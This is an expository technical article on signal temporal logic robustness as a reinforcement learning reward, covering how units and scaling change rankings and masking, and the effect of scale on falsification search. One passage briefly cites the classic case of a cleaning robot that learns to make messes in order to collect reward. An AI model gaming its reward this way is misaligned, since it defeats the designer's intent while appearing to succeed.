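# Units, scaling and saturation in temporal logic robustness rewards

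## How a temporal logic formula becomes a reward

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for requirements on real-valued signals over time, such as "always keep 0.5 m from obstacles". Maler and Nickovic introduced it in 2004 to check traces, or records of a system's behaviour, produced by numerical simulators. An STL formula and a trace together determine a number called the robustness, which is positive when the behaviour meets the requirement and negative when it does not. Its size measures how far the behaviour is from the boundary between the two. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have used robustness as a reward in reinforcement learning.

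Reinforcement learning trains a controller, or agent, by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its surroundings, acts, and receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, or episodes, it adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to raise the total reward it can expect. The designer therefore has to express everything they want from the agent through the reward.

### Formulas and their robustness

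The smallest part of an STL formula is a predicate, an inequality h(x) ≥ 0 on the state x, where the designer chooses the function h. For a delivery robot that must stay at least 0.5 m from obstacles, h can be the distance to the nearest obstacle minus 0.5. Predicates combine through "not", "and" and "or", and through three temporal operators. "Always" requires its subformula to hold at every moment of a time interval, and "eventually" requires it to hold at some moment in the interval. "Until" requires its second subformula to hold at some moment in the interval and its first to hold up to then, as in "keep the gripper closed until the hand reaches the slot".

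Suppose the delivery robot must also never drive faster than 1.5 m/s, and must at some point come within 0.5 m of its goal. Write d for its distance to the nearest obstacle, v for its speed and g for its distance to the goal. With every operator ranging over the whole episode, the task is:

always (d − 0.5 ≥ 0) and always (1.5 − v ≥ 0) and eventually (0.5 − g ≥ 0)

A trace either satisfies this formula or violates it, and for many purposes that verdict is too coarse. Donzé and Maler, in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, point out that a yes-or-no reading of x ≤ c treats a value just above c the same as one far above it, although a small change to the system might repair only the first. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, illustrate the problem with two signals that both meet the requirement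 "after falling below −10, rise above 10 within 2 time units". One of them barely meets it, and a little bounded noise makes that signal violate it.

Unlike the true-or-false verdict, robustness measures how far a formula is from the boundary between satisfaction and violation. The calculation starts from the margin of each predicate, which is the value h(x) in the units of h, and works outward through the formula with one rule for each operator. Below, ρ(φ, t) is the robustness of formula φ at time t, and [a, b] is the interval attached to a temporal operator.

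| Formula | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|
| h(x) ≥ 0 | h(x(t)), the margin |
| not φ | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| φ or ψ | the larger of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| always[a, b] φ | the minimum of ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t + a to t + b |
| eventually[a, b] φ | the maximum of ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t + a to t + b |
| φ until[a, b] ψ | the maximum, for t′ from t + a to t + b, of the smaller of ρ(ψ, t′) and the minimum of ρ(φ, t″) for t″ from t up to t′ |

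The last rule follows the English meaning of "φ until ψ". For every moment t′ at which ψ might come true, it computes a score, which is the lower of how well ψ holds at t′ and how well φ held at its worst moment before t′. The result is the highest of these scores.

The minimum and maximum in robustness come from true/false logic. Donzé and Maler first write "true" as +1 and "false" as −1. On those two values, the minimum is "and", the maximum is "or", and a change of sign is "not". "Always" and "eventually" are then "and" and "or" applied over time. To get robustness, they keep these rules and replace only the +1 or −1 for each basic condition with that condition's margin.

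Robustness is sound, meaning that a positive value implies that the trace satisfies the formula and a negative value implies that the trace violates it. We can check this at each operator in the formula, since the smaller of two numbers is positive only if both are, and the larger is positive only if at least one is. Fainekos and Pappas proved soundness for metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL, and they note that a robustness of exactly zero doesn't show whether the formula is satisfied. For example, when h(x) = 0, the predicate holds and its negation fails, but both have robustness zero.

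The absolute value of the robustness also indicates how much change the verdict can withstand. If every margin in the formula shifts by less than this value at every moment, the verdict stays the same, because minimums, maximums and sign changes cannot enlarge a shift. The guarantee is cautious, since the signal may tolerate larger shifts. In an example from Fainekos and Pappas, a signal stays at 0 and must always lie either between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. Together the two ranges cover −2 to 2, so the signal could move by 2 before it failed, but the rules give a robustness of 1.

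In their version, every margin is a distance in the state space, under one metric that the user fixes in advance. STL drops this restriction and accepts any function h, which is convenient for the designer but does not guarantee that two margins are comparable.

The operators only select among margins and flip signs, so a formula's robustness always equals, up to sign, the margin of some predicate at some moment. That predicate is called the binding predicate. A small change in any other margin does not change the score.

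### From score to reward

Without a formula, the designer usually writes the reward by hand, typically as a weighted sum of distances and penalties. *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (Li, Vasile and Belta, 2016) starts from the problem that a policy can maximize such a reward without doing the task. It repeats the well-known example of an office-cleaning robot that earns a reward for each mess it clears up, and so may learn to make a mess first. When the reward is robustness, soundness rules out one version of this failure, because a trajectory cannot score above zero without satisfying the formula. The formula itself may still leave out something the designer cares about.

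A reward of 1 for satisfaction and 0 for violation would be just as faithful to the formula, so the case for using robustness instead is mostly that it helps learning. *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning* (Jones, Aksaray and colleagues, 2015) compared maximizing the probability of satisfying a formula with maximizing its expected robustness. When no policy can satisfy the formula, every policy has probability zero, so the probability does not distinguish between them, but expected robustness is still higher for the policy that comes closest.

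The same group tested the two aims on a small grid of 16 cells, where a simulated agent had to keep returning to two regions, visiting each of them within every window of two time steps. As Aksaray, Jones and colleagues (2016), in *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, report, after 2,000 training episodes the policy trained on robustness satisfied the formula in 93.6% of 500 runs, and the policy trained on the probability of satisfaction in 73.2%. This cannot mean that robustness is the better definition of success, because a policy that truly maximized the probability of satisfaction could not, by definition, satisfy the formula less often than another. Aksaray and colleagues put the gap down to the search. Robustness gives "partial credit" for a near miss, so the agent can tell which failures to build on, whereas a reward for satisfaction alone leaves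 it searching more or less at random until it first succeeds. (Both training methods also rest on approximations, which may account for some of the difference.)

Li and colleagues extended the idea from small grids to continuous motion and a physical robot. Standard STL attaches a time bound to every temporal operator, but someone who wants a robot to put a beer in the fridge may have no deadline in mind for opening the door. Instead of STL, they used their own language, truncated linear temporal logic, which does not require time bounds. It keeps the same minimum and maximum rules, so their findings about the reward also apply to STL.

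In simulation, they trained a three-jointed arm on two tasks and compared robustness with two hand-written rewards. One gave fixed amounts for events such as reaching the goal, and the other summed weighted distances. On the simpler task, reaching a goal while avoiding two obstacles, a well-tuned weighted sum did about as well as robustness. On the harder task, visiting three goals in a set order, robustness did much better than both, and the arm learned nothing useful from the fixed rewards. These comparisons scored every agent by robustness, which favours the agent trained on it.

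The physical test does not have that weakness. A Baxter robot had to put a slice of bread into a toaster without hitting the toaster or the table, keeping its gripper closed until it reached the slot and open afterwards. The policy trained on robustness succeeded in all ten trials, while the one trained on a hand-tuned weighted sum failed to learn the task because it never got the gripper's timing right. This is only one task and ten trials, but Li and colleagues offer a general explanation. A weighted sum depends on having the right weights, and searching exhaustively for them on a physical robot is not feasible. Robustness has no weights to tune, and at any instant it directs the agent's effort to the binding predicate, which is the bottleneck. They also warn that the reward may be "susceptible to scaling", and they had rescaled the gripper's margins by hand to match the others.

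A designer who uses robustness as a reward must also decide when to give it. Li and colleagues gave it once, at the end of the episode, because the score depends on the whole trajectory. Many standard algorithms expect a reward at each step and assume that it depends only on the current state and action (the Markov property). Robustness breaks that assumption because it can depend on the past, such as whether the robot has ever been near its goal. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, warn that this dependence on history can destabilize learning or even make it diverge. The common remedy is to add recent states to what the agent observes, but the number of distinct states then grows quickly. On Aksaray and colleagues' grid of 16 cells, a memory of three steps produces 676. Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2026), in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning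 for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, avoid the problem by training without the robustness score and rewarding the agent for staying inside a moving region of space that guarantees satisfaction.

Robustness can be given as a reward step by step. In *Structured Reward Shaping using Signal Temporal Logic specifications*, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh compute it over a short window of the trajectory, 15 steps long for a simulated cart that balances a pole, and reward each state in the window with its own value. The agent learns faster from this local feedback, but it then maximizes the sum of window scores, which can be high even if one window contains a violation.

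Krsmanović and Finkbeiner (2026), in *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning*, instead reward the agent with the change in robustness. After each step, they compute the robustness of the trajectory so far and subtract the previous value. If the successive values are −2.0, −1.2, −0.3 and 0.2, the rewards are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5. Without discounting, which gives later rewards less weight, these add up to 2.2, the final value minus the first. The first value depends only on where the agent starts, so the agent can increase its total reward only by raising the final robustness. However, once the agent has broken an "always" requirement, no later action can raise the minimum over time, and the differences may stay at zero for the rest of the episode. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner therefore add a penalty at every step that violates such a requirement.

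### Two trajectories of the delivery robot

All of these schemes take their numbers from the same comparison of margins, which two trajectories of the delivery robot illustrate. On trajectory A, the robot stays at least 0.7 m from obstacles, never exceeds 1.0 m/s, and gets within 0.2 m of its goal. On trajectory B, it stays at least 1.1 m from obstacles, reaches a top speed of 1.4 m/s, and gets equally close to the goal. The two "always" requirements use the margin at the worst moment, and the "eventually" requirement uses the margin at the best moment.

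| | Trajectory A | Trajectory B |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance margin | 0.2 m | 0.6 m |
| Speed margin | 0.5 m/s | 0.1 m/s |
| Goal margin | 0.3 m | 0.3 m |
| Robustness | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Binding predicate | clearance | speed |

Both trajectories satisfy the formula. A has a robustness of min(0.2, 0.5, 0.3) = 0.2, set by the clearance predicate, and B has a robustness of min(0.6, 0.1, 0.3) = 0.1, set by the speed predicate. An agent trained on robustness will therefore prefer A to B.

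That preference depends on comparing 0.2 metres with 0.1 metres per second. The two quantities have no common unit, so taking their minimum requires ignoring the units.

The logic also sets no upper limit on a margin. The robot meets the clearance requirement at 0.5 m, but the clearance margin keeps growing as the robot retreats across open floor, and the reward grows with it whenever clearance is the binding predicate. The goal margin cannot exceed 0.5 m, because a distance cannot fall below zero, and the speed margin cannot exceed 1.5 m/s, which it reaches when the robot stands still. Those limits come from the geometry and the robot's motion.

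## Why the minimum depends on the choice of units

The designer could write the delivery robot's speed limit as 1.5 m/s or 5.4 km/h. Converting it from m/s to km/h multiplies the speed margin by 3.6 but does not change the two distance margins.

| | Trajectory A | Trajectory B |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance margin | 0.2 m | 0.6 m |
| Speed margin | 1.8 km/h | 0.36 km/h |
| Goal margin | 0.3 m | 0.3 m |
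| Robustness | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Binding predicate | clearance | goal |

A still scores 0.2, but B has gone from 0.1 to 0.3, so an agent trained on robustness will now prefer B, even though the trajectories and the task are unchanged. The preference switches when the conversion factor passes 2, because B's speed margin then exceeds A's clearance margin. B scores 0.194 in knots, just below A, and 0.224 in miles per hour, just above it.

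### Rescaling one margin at a time

More generally, multiplying each predicate's margin by its own positive constant cannot change the sign of the robustness, which depends only on the signs of the margins. Soundness therefore holds for any choice of units, and a trajectory with positive robustness always ranks above one with negative robustness.

The constants also cannot reverse the order of two trajectories if one of them has the larger margin on every predicate. They matter when there is a trade-off, as here, where A is slower and B is further from obstacles. If the designer makes the constant for speed small enough, speed binds on both trajectories and A wins. If they shrink the constant for clearance instead, clearance binds on both and B wins. For any two trajectories that satisfy a list of requirements joined by "and", the designer can make either one win by choosing the units, provided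 each beats the other on at least one requirement.

The constants also affect which improvements the agent can detect. The gradient of the score, which gives the change in behaviour that would raise it fastest, comes entirely from the binding predicate. On trajectory B with speed in m/s, driving slightly slower raises the score, but getting slightly closer to the goal does not. With speed in km/h, the reverse is true. Even where speed binds in both units, the size of the gradient differs. Slowing down by 0.01 m/s raises the score by 0.01 when speed is in m/s and by 0.036 when it is in km/h.

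### Which scale dominates

When one predicate usually produces margins in the tens and another in the thousands, which one sets the score depends on the operator and the signs of the margins. "And" takes the minimum. If both requirements hold, the margins might be 30 and 2,000, and the score is 30. If both fail, the margins might be −30 and −2,000, and the score is −2,000. "Or" takes the maximum, so the score is 2,000 in the first case and −30 in the second.

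| | "And" (minimum) | "Or" (maximum) |
|---|---|---|
| Both satisfied | the small-number predicate usually binds | the large-number predicate usually binds |
| Both violated | the large-number predicate usually binds | the small-number predicate usually binds |
| One satisfied, one violated | the violated predicate binds | the satisfied predicate binds |

Only the last row is independent of scale. An agent that starts out violating two requirements joined by "and" will at first work mostly on the one measured in larger numbers. Once it satisfies both, most of its reward comes from the one measured in smaller numbers.

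Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification*, call this the scale problem. They encountered it in falsification, the search for an input that makes a system violate its formula. In their example, a car's speed must be above 20 whenever its engine runs above 4,000 revolutions per minute (rpm). Equivalently, at every moment either the engine speed is at most 4,000 rpm or the car's speed is above 20, so the score at each moment is the larger of 4,000 − rpm and speed − 20. At 2,000 rpm and a speed of 50, the margins are 2,000 and 30, so small changes in the car's speed have no effect on the score. At 4,700 rpm and a speed of 5, both conditions fail, with margins of −700 and −15, and small changes in engine speed have no effect. This is masking, the loss of information about one predicate because another sets the minimum or maximum.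 Switching to revolutions per hour multiplies the engine's margin by 60 and makes the masking worse.

Masking also makes the score hard to interpret. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) gives an example with a robustness of 45, where either the speed must stay below 50 for 10 seconds or the engine must exceed 2,700 rpm within 30 seconds. A car whose speed peaked at 5 would have a speed margin of 45, out of a possible 50. An engine that peaked at 2,745 rpm would also have a margin of 45, out of a possible 2,100. The same score could therefore mean that the car met the speed requirement by nearly the largest possible margin or that it only just met the engine requirement.

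The size of a margin depends on the threshold as well as the unit. *Learning Model Checking and the Kernel Trick for Signal Temporal Logic* (2022) compares the predicates x ≥ 10 and x ≥ 10,000,000 on trajectories that typically stay between −3 and 3. Both predicates are always false on this data, so they are interchangeable as yes-or-no conditions, but their margins are about −10 and −10 million. If they were joined with "and", the second would set the score at every moment, even though both use the same variable and unit.

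### Many functions for one requirement

Changing the unit is only one way to rewrite a predicate. The conditions h(x) ≥ 0, 2h(x) ≥ 0 and h(x)³ ≥ 0 hold in the same states, as does g(x) ≥ 0 for any function g that always has the same sign as h. The true-or-false meaning of an STL formula therefore doesn't determine its robustness, which also depends on the function the designer picks for each predicate.

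With everything back in metres and seconds, the designer might write the robot's speed limit as 3 − 2v ≥ 0 instead of 1.5 − v ≥ 0. That doubles the speed margins, so A and B tie at 0.2. If the designer instead keeps the original speed limit and cubes the clearance margin, A's clearance margin falls from 0.2 to 0.008 and B's from 0.6 to 0.216. A then scores 0.008 and B scores 0.1, so B wins. Like rescaling, cubing can change how the agent weighs clearance against speed. It can also change how the agent values extra clearance at different distances, because it shrinks margins below 1 and enlarges those above 1.

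Linear predicates have a partial remedy. *Robustness Analysis for Value-Freezing Signal Temporal Logic* (2013), which extends STL so that a formula can refer to earlier signal values, divides the value of each linear predicate by a norm (a measure of overall size) of its coefficients. This cancels the factor of 2 in 3 − 2v, so both versions of the speed limit give the same margin. The division is meant to approximate the distance from the signal to the boundary of the requirement, but a distance that combines positions and speeds still depends on their units. If the robot reports its speed in km/h, the limit becomes 5.4 − v ≥ 0, the coefficient of v still has size 1, and the margin is again 3.6 times larger.

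### Robustness as a distance

Fainekos and Pappas began with this idea of distance, and their definition shows where the choice of units enters. With d as the user's metric on states, the distance between two signals is the largest gap between them at any moment:

D(s, s′) = the supremum over t of d(s(t), s′(t))

If a signal satisfies the formula, its "robustness degree" is its distance from the set of signals that violate the formula. If the signal violates the formula, the degree is minus its distance from the set of signals that satisfy it. The step-by-step rules, which use minimum and maximum, generally give a cautious estimate of this degree. Fainekos and Pappas also prove that the estimate is exact for a satisfied formula that combines its basic conditions using only "and" and "always".

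The robot's clearance and speed requirements together have that form, so the minimum is the size of the smallest disturbance that could break either one. To measure that disturbance, d has to combine a gap in metres with a gap in metres per second. One natural choice is the larger of the position gap and τ times the speed gap, for some time τ in seconds. The margins then match the original ones in m/s when τ = 1 s and the ones in km/h when τ = 3.6 s. Writing the speed limit in km/h therefore has the same effect as counting a speed error of 1 m/s as equal to a position error of 3.6 m.

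In STL, the designer can make this choice without noticing, through the units of h. Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) discuss this problem in *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic*. Their logic is a more expressive relative of STL in which a formula can also range over unknown values and times, as in "the signal must settle near some level within 10 seconds". They define the margin of a comparison as the difference between its two sides, so it has the unit of the quantities compared. When a formula joins comparisons in different units, the maximum compares incompatible quantities, and the result "lacks a direct physical interpretation". They trace this limitation to the standard robustness of STL. In their logic it can arise even with a single signal, because a formula can compare times as well as values and so mix seconds with metres. To mitigate the problem, they suggest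 making the quantities dimensionless first.

### One factor for all margins, or one for each

It may seem odd that the minimum has this problem, since researchers describe it as scale-invariant. Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, list scale invariance among the properties they want from any operator 𝒜 that stands for "and". They require that, for every α ≥ 0,

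𝒜(αρ₁, …, αρₘ) = α𝒜(ρ₁, …, ρₘ)

Their reason is that a learning algorithm should behave similarly whatever the order of magnitude of the margins, which the designer may not know in advance. The minimum has this property. If the designer converts metres to centimetres and metres per second to centimetres per second, all the robot's margins grow by a factor of 100, so A scores 20, B scores 10, and the ranking stays the same.

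Some alternatives to the minimum fail even this test. In the arithmetic-geometric mean metric, which Varnai and Dimarogonas compare with the minimum, the score for M positive margins is the M-th root of the product of all the (1 + ρᵢ), minus 1. Consider a trajectory with margins of 0.9 m and 4 m and another with margins of 2 m and 2 m. In metres, the first scores higher, at about 2.08 against 2. In centimetres, the second scores higher, at 200 against about 190. The ranking changes even though both margins share a unit in each calculation, because the added 1 represents one metre in the first and one centimetre in the second.

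But the property applies only when every margin is multiplied by the same factor α. Switching only the speed to km/h multiplies one margin by 3.6 and leaves the others unchanged, so the property doesn't cover it. Varnai and Dimarogonas also designed a new operator to have all the properties on their list. For positive margins, it is a weighted average in which the weight of ρᵢ is exp(−ν(ρᵢ − ρ_min)/ρ_min), where ρ_min is the smallest margin and ν controls how close the average stays to the minimum. A factor common to all the margins cancels in the exponent, but separate factors do not. With ν = 3, the value in their simulations, the average of the robot's three margins is 0.22 for A and 0.10 for B when speed is in m/s. In km/h it is 0.22 for A and 0.33 for B, so the preference flips, as it does with the minimum.

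### Rankings that survive any change of units

Units would no longer be a problem for the designer if the method of combining margins kept its ranking when each predicate's margin was multiplied by a separate factor. Economists have studied the same question in social choice theory, with people in place of predicates. A social welfare ordering ranks outcomes by how well off each person is. A person's utility (the number that measures their well-being) is "ratio-scale measurable" if it has a fixed zero but an arbitrary unit. If nothing links one person's unit to another's, their utilities are not comparable, and the ranking should not depend on the units. Margins have the same structure, since zero marks the boundary of the requirement and the designer chooses the unit. Similarly, Welsch, in *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices*, calls an environmental index meaningful only if its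 orderings do not depend on the units of its variables.

Weymark and Tsui (1997), in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, worked out which rankings pass. In terms of margins, they assume three things:

- If one trajectory has a larger margin than another on every predicate, it ranks higher (the weak Pareto principle).
- The ranking is continuous, so a strict preference survives sufficiently small changes in the margins.
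- Multiplying each margin by its own positive constant, the same constant for every trajectory, never changes the ranking.

When all margins are positive, the only rankings that meet these conditions order trajectories by

ρ₁^w₁ × ρ₂^w₂ × … × ρₙ^wₙ

with weights wᵢ that are zero or positive and not all zero. Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas function. If the weights add up to 1, which the designer can arrange without affecting the ranking, it is a weighted geometric mean.

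This ranking does not depend on the choice of units. Multiplying the first margin by k multiplies every trajectory's score by k^w₁, so the order stays the same. With equal weights, the product of the robot's margins is 0.030 for A and 0.018 for B in m/s, and 0.108 for A and 0.065 for B in km/h. A scores higher in both units, by the same ratio.

To prove that no other ranking meets the conditions, we can start by taking logarithms of the margins. Multiplying a margin by k adds log k to its logarithm, so the third condition means that shifting all the points by the same vector never changes their order. If a point y ranks equal to the origin, shifting both by y shows that 2y ranks equal to y, and hence to the origin. Similar shifts give sums and fractions of such points, and continuity extends this to all real multiples, so these points form a flat subspace through the origin. The remaining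 points rank either above or below the origin. By continuity these two groups can't touch, so the subspace must be large enough to separate them, as a line separates two halves of a plane. It therefore has an equation of the form w₁y₁ + … + wₙyₙ = 0. Shifting it gives all the other sets of equally ranked points, so the ranking follows the weighted sum of the logarithms. Exponentiating turns this sum into the product above, and the Pareto principle rules out negative weights.

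None of the three conditions is specific to "and", so a unit-free score for "or" would also have to be a weighted geometric mean wherever all its margins are positive. Only the weights could distinguish the two operators there. Zhang and colleagues doubted that any fixed set of operators could easily escape the scale problem, and noted that replacing "or" and "and" with addition and multiplication does not solve it. The theorem supports their doubt, since addition fails the third condition and multiplication meets all three only while the margins stay positive.

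### What the geometric mean gives up

Unlike the minimum, the geometric mean can rise when the worst margin shrinks. Suppose a third trajectory halves A's clearance margin to 0.1 m and drives at no more than 0.3 m/s, which raises the speed margin to 1.2 m/s, with the goal margin unchanged. The product of its margins is 0.036, so the geometric mean ranks it above A, even though it passes closer to an obstacle. The minimum in metres and seconds is higher for A, at 0.2 compared with 0.1. The geometric mean also lacks the minimum's guarantee, because its value does not show how large a disturbance the trajectory could withstand.

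The designer still has to set priorities, but does so through the weights instead of the units. With equal weights, 1% more clearance margin counts as much as 1% more speed margin. If the designer doubles the weight on clearance, B ranks above A, with a score of 0.0108 against 0.0060.

Margins can also be negative, especially early in training, which is a more serious problem for a reward. The product of two negative margins is positive, so two violations would look like success. No other formula can fix this without dropping one of the three conditions. Weymark and Tsui show that when margins may take any sign, the only rankings that satisfy all three are "strongly dictatorial", meaning they follow one margin and ignore all the others.

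Nebel (2023), in *Strong dictatorship via ratio-scale measurable utilities*, gives a simpler proof, and its central step shows why "and" fails. Let (0, 0) represent a trajectory exactly on the boundary of two requirements. A continuous and sound score for "and" must place every trajectory that violates just one requirement below (0, 0). It must also place (0, −1) below (0, 0), because both margins are smaller than those of (0.1, −0.5), which violates only the second requirement. By continuity, (0, −1) also ranks below some point (−δ, 0) close to (0, 0), and by the same reasoning (−δ, 0) ranks below some point (0, −ε) that is closer still. Multiplying the second margin by ε moves (0, −1) to (0, −ε) and leaves (−δ, 0) unchanged. Since a change of units should preserve the ranking, (0, −ε) should rank below (−δ, 0), which contradicts the order just found.

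A reward of 1 for satisfaction and 0 for violation does not depend on units either. The theorem does not apply to it because it is not continuous and does not rise with the margins.

The third condition can be relaxed without giving up what motivated it. *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice* (Morreau and Weymark, 2016) takes up a point made by the economist Amartya Sen and argues that the condition does not distinguish between two events. A number can double because the thing it measures has doubled or because someone has halved the unit. It is reasonable to insist that the ranking stay the same only in the second case, but a rule that receives numbers without their scales must treat both cases alike. Morreau and Weymark therefore record the scale along with each number, and they show that many more rankings then become available.

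The designer can make the robot's minimum independent of the units used to record speed by fixing reference units and converting every margin to them before comparing. With metres and metres per second as the reference, a log in km/h gives the same scores as a log in m/s, and A wins either way. The rule still treats one metre of clearance as equal to one metre per second of speed. The designer has to justify that equivalence from the task, for instance from how accurately the robot can hold its distance and speed.

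## What unequal scales do to automated search

The clearest measurements of the scale problem come from falsification, in which engineers search for an input that makes a simulated system violate its requirements. The search program, called a falsifier, proposes an input, runs the simulation, computes the formula's robustness and uses that value to choose the next input. It stops once the robustness falls below zero.

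*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) describes a simple case in which a simulated car with an automatic transmission must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. The falsifier chooses ten numbers, seven for the throttle over a 50-second run and three for the brake. If it sets the first three throttle values to the maximum and the rest to zero, the car peaks at 119.6 within the 20 seconds, and the robustness is about 0.4. With full throttle throughout, the car reaches 120.2 and the robustness is about −0.2, so the falsifier has found a violation.

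### From falsification to learning

A falsifier minimizes the robustness that a learning agent maximizes. Negating a formula flips the sign of its robustness, so minimizing a formula's robustness is the same as maximizing that of its negation. Negation also swaps "and" with "or". A falsifier trying to break "A and B" therefore has the same optimization problem as an agent rewarded for achieving "not A or not B", and a falsifier trying to break "A or B" has the same problem as an agent rewarded for achieving "not A and not B". Findings about masking in falsification therefore also apply to rewards, once "and" and "or" are swapped.

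A falsifier needs only one input that violates the requirement and can stop when it finds one, whereas an agent has to learn a policy that copes with many situations. Its reward keeps increasing with the margin after it has met the requirement. The agent also has to act before the trajectory is complete, when the final robustness is still unknown. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) handles this by computing an interval that must contain the final value.

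All the experiments below use an optimizer called CMA-ES, except the last, which uses a language model to propose inputs. CMA-ES draws a batch of candidate inputs at random, ranks them by score, and shifts its next draw towards the best ones. Only the ranking matters, so multiplying the whole score by 1,000 would make essentially no difference. Rescaling a single signal can change the outcome only by changing the ranking. Many learning algorithms also respond to the size of the reward, but these experiments do not measure that effect.

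### One requirement at several scales

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of scale by multiplying one output of a simulated system by a power of ten and multiplying the matching threshold in the formula by the same factor. This changes the relative size of the margins but not which inputs violate the requirement. They did this for 15 requirements at four scales each, with 30 trials at every setting.

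Breach, a widely used falsification tool, minimizes the ordinary robustness of the whole formula. Zhang and colleagues compared it with their own method, which works on one subformula at a time. One of the requirements, AT5 number 5, is that the car's speed stays below 134 and its engine speed below 4,780 rpm for 30 seconds. The table gives the number of trials, out of 30, in which each method found a violation.

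| Factor applied to speed | 0.01 | 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach | 30 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| One subformula at a time | 29 | 27 | 29 | 27 |

Breach went from succeeding in every trial to succeeding in none on the same car with the same limits. At the two larger factors, every trial ran for the full 600 seconds.

The second method treats the choice of subformula as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler facing slot machines with unknown payouts must divide their plays between the machine that has paid best so far and machines they have hardly tried. Here, each subformula is a machine. In each round, the method picks a subformula, uses the optimizer to generate a new input based only on earlier rounds with that subformula, and records only that subformula's robustness.

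To decide which subformula is paying off, Zhang and colleagues define a reward called the hill-climbing gain:

gain = (largest robustness so far − latest robustness) / largest robustness so far

Both values in the fraction belong to the same subformula, so its unit cancels. If the speed margin has fallen from 100 to 40, the gain is 0.6. If the engine margin has fallen from 2,000 to 1,900 rpm, the gain is 0.05, and it would still be 0.05 in revolutions per hour. The version in the table chooses between subformulas with a standard rule called UCB1. It picks the one with the highest value of

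average gain + c√(2 ln(k − 1) / N)

where k is the number of the current round, N is how often the method has already picked that subformula, and c is a constant. The second term is large for a subformula that the method has rarely tried, so the method returns to it from time to time.

This is enough for "and", because violating either part violates the whole. For "or", both parts must fail at the same moment. In the earlier example, the car's speed had to be above 20 whenever the engine exceeded 4,000 rpm, so a violation needs a fast engine and a slow car at once. When the method works on the car's speed, it measures the speed margin only at moments when the engine is above 4,000 rpm, so a negative margin means both parts have failed together. The method depends on each part being fairly easy to violate separately, since otherwise there would be few moments at which to measure the other.

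The results for all 15 requirements are less extreme than those for AT5 number 5, but they show the same contrast. Each row below averages five versions of a requirement with different thresholds. AT1 requires the car's speed to be above a threshold whenever the car is in third gear. AFC1 requires an engine's fuel controller to keep the ratio of air to fuel close to its target in normal operation. Zhang and colleagues rescaled speed in AT1 and AT5 and the deviation from the target ratio in AFC1.

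| Average successes out of 30 | ×0.01 | ×1 | ×10 | ×100 | ×1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1, Breach | 30.0 | 20.2 | 15.4 | – | 19.8 |
| AT1, bandit | 29.4 | 29.2 | 28.2 | – | 29.4 |
| AT5, Breach | 29.6 | 11.2 | 0.4 | – | 0.2 |
| AT5, bandit | 29.4 | 28.0 | 27.6 | – | 28.0 |
| AFC1, Breach | – | 14.4 | 16.6 | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| AFC1, bandit | – | 16.4 | 17.8 | 17.0 | 15.0 |

The variation along each row is the best evidence about scale. The gap between the two methods at a factor of 1 is partly due to the bandit method's wider exploration. The bandit method also did better than Breach overall on a separate set of 60 requirements that Zhang and colleagues had not rescaled.

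### Equal magnitudes and attainable limits

Bringing signals to a similar size before comparing them can make automated search less successful. Speeds in AT5 are around a hundred and engine speeds are in the thousands, so multiplying speed by 10 makes them roughly comparable. The table shows that this lowered Breach's average from 11.2 successes to 0.4. (Zhang and colleagues describe the drop as 14.1 to 0.4, but the 14.1 includes three easier versions that they did not rescale.) Breach did best when speed was multiplied by 0.01, which made the two signals even more unequal.

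When Zhang and colleagues monitored the search on one of these requirements, they found that Breach was searching for inputs that would push the engine past 4,780 rpm. The simulated car cannot run its engine that fast, so only the speed limit can be broken.

Suppose that a trial of AT5 number 5 reaches a top speed of 124 and a top engine speed of 4,750 rpm. In the original units, the margins are 10 and 30. The smaller margin sets the score, so Breach looks for inputs that make the car go faster. With speed multiplied by 10, the margins are 100 and 30. The engine margin now sets the score, and a slightly faster car does not improve it. The search can bring the engine margin closer to zero, but never below it. With speed multiplied by 0.01, the speed margin cannot exceed 1.34, so it sets the score unless the engine comes within 1.34 rpm of its limit. The search then focuses almost entirely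 on the car's speed limit, which can be broken.

Two margins of similar size can therefore differ in whether any input can change their sign. This depends on how the car behaves and cannot be determined from a signal's range of values. The factor of 0.01 worked because the speed limit happened to be the one the car could exceed. If the car could have exceeded only the engine limit, the same factor would have directed the search to the speed limit.

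For a learning agent, the counterpart of AT5 is a reward for reaching either a speed of 134 or an engine speed of 4,780 rpm. With speed multiplied by 10, the agent could spend its training trying to reach an engine speed it can never reach. Exactly the same problem doesn't arise with "and", because one impossible requirement makes the whole task impossible at any scale. But a requirement that is possible and slow to improve can still determine the reward for a long time, and the agent then gets no credit for progress on the others.

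### Searching larger formulas

The bandit method covers formulas with two subformulas under an "always". QB-robustness (2021) extends the idea to larger formulas by combining quantitative and Boolean evaluation. At each "and" or "or", the search selects one part to measure the margin of and checks only whether the other parts are true or false, so it never compares margins from different parts.

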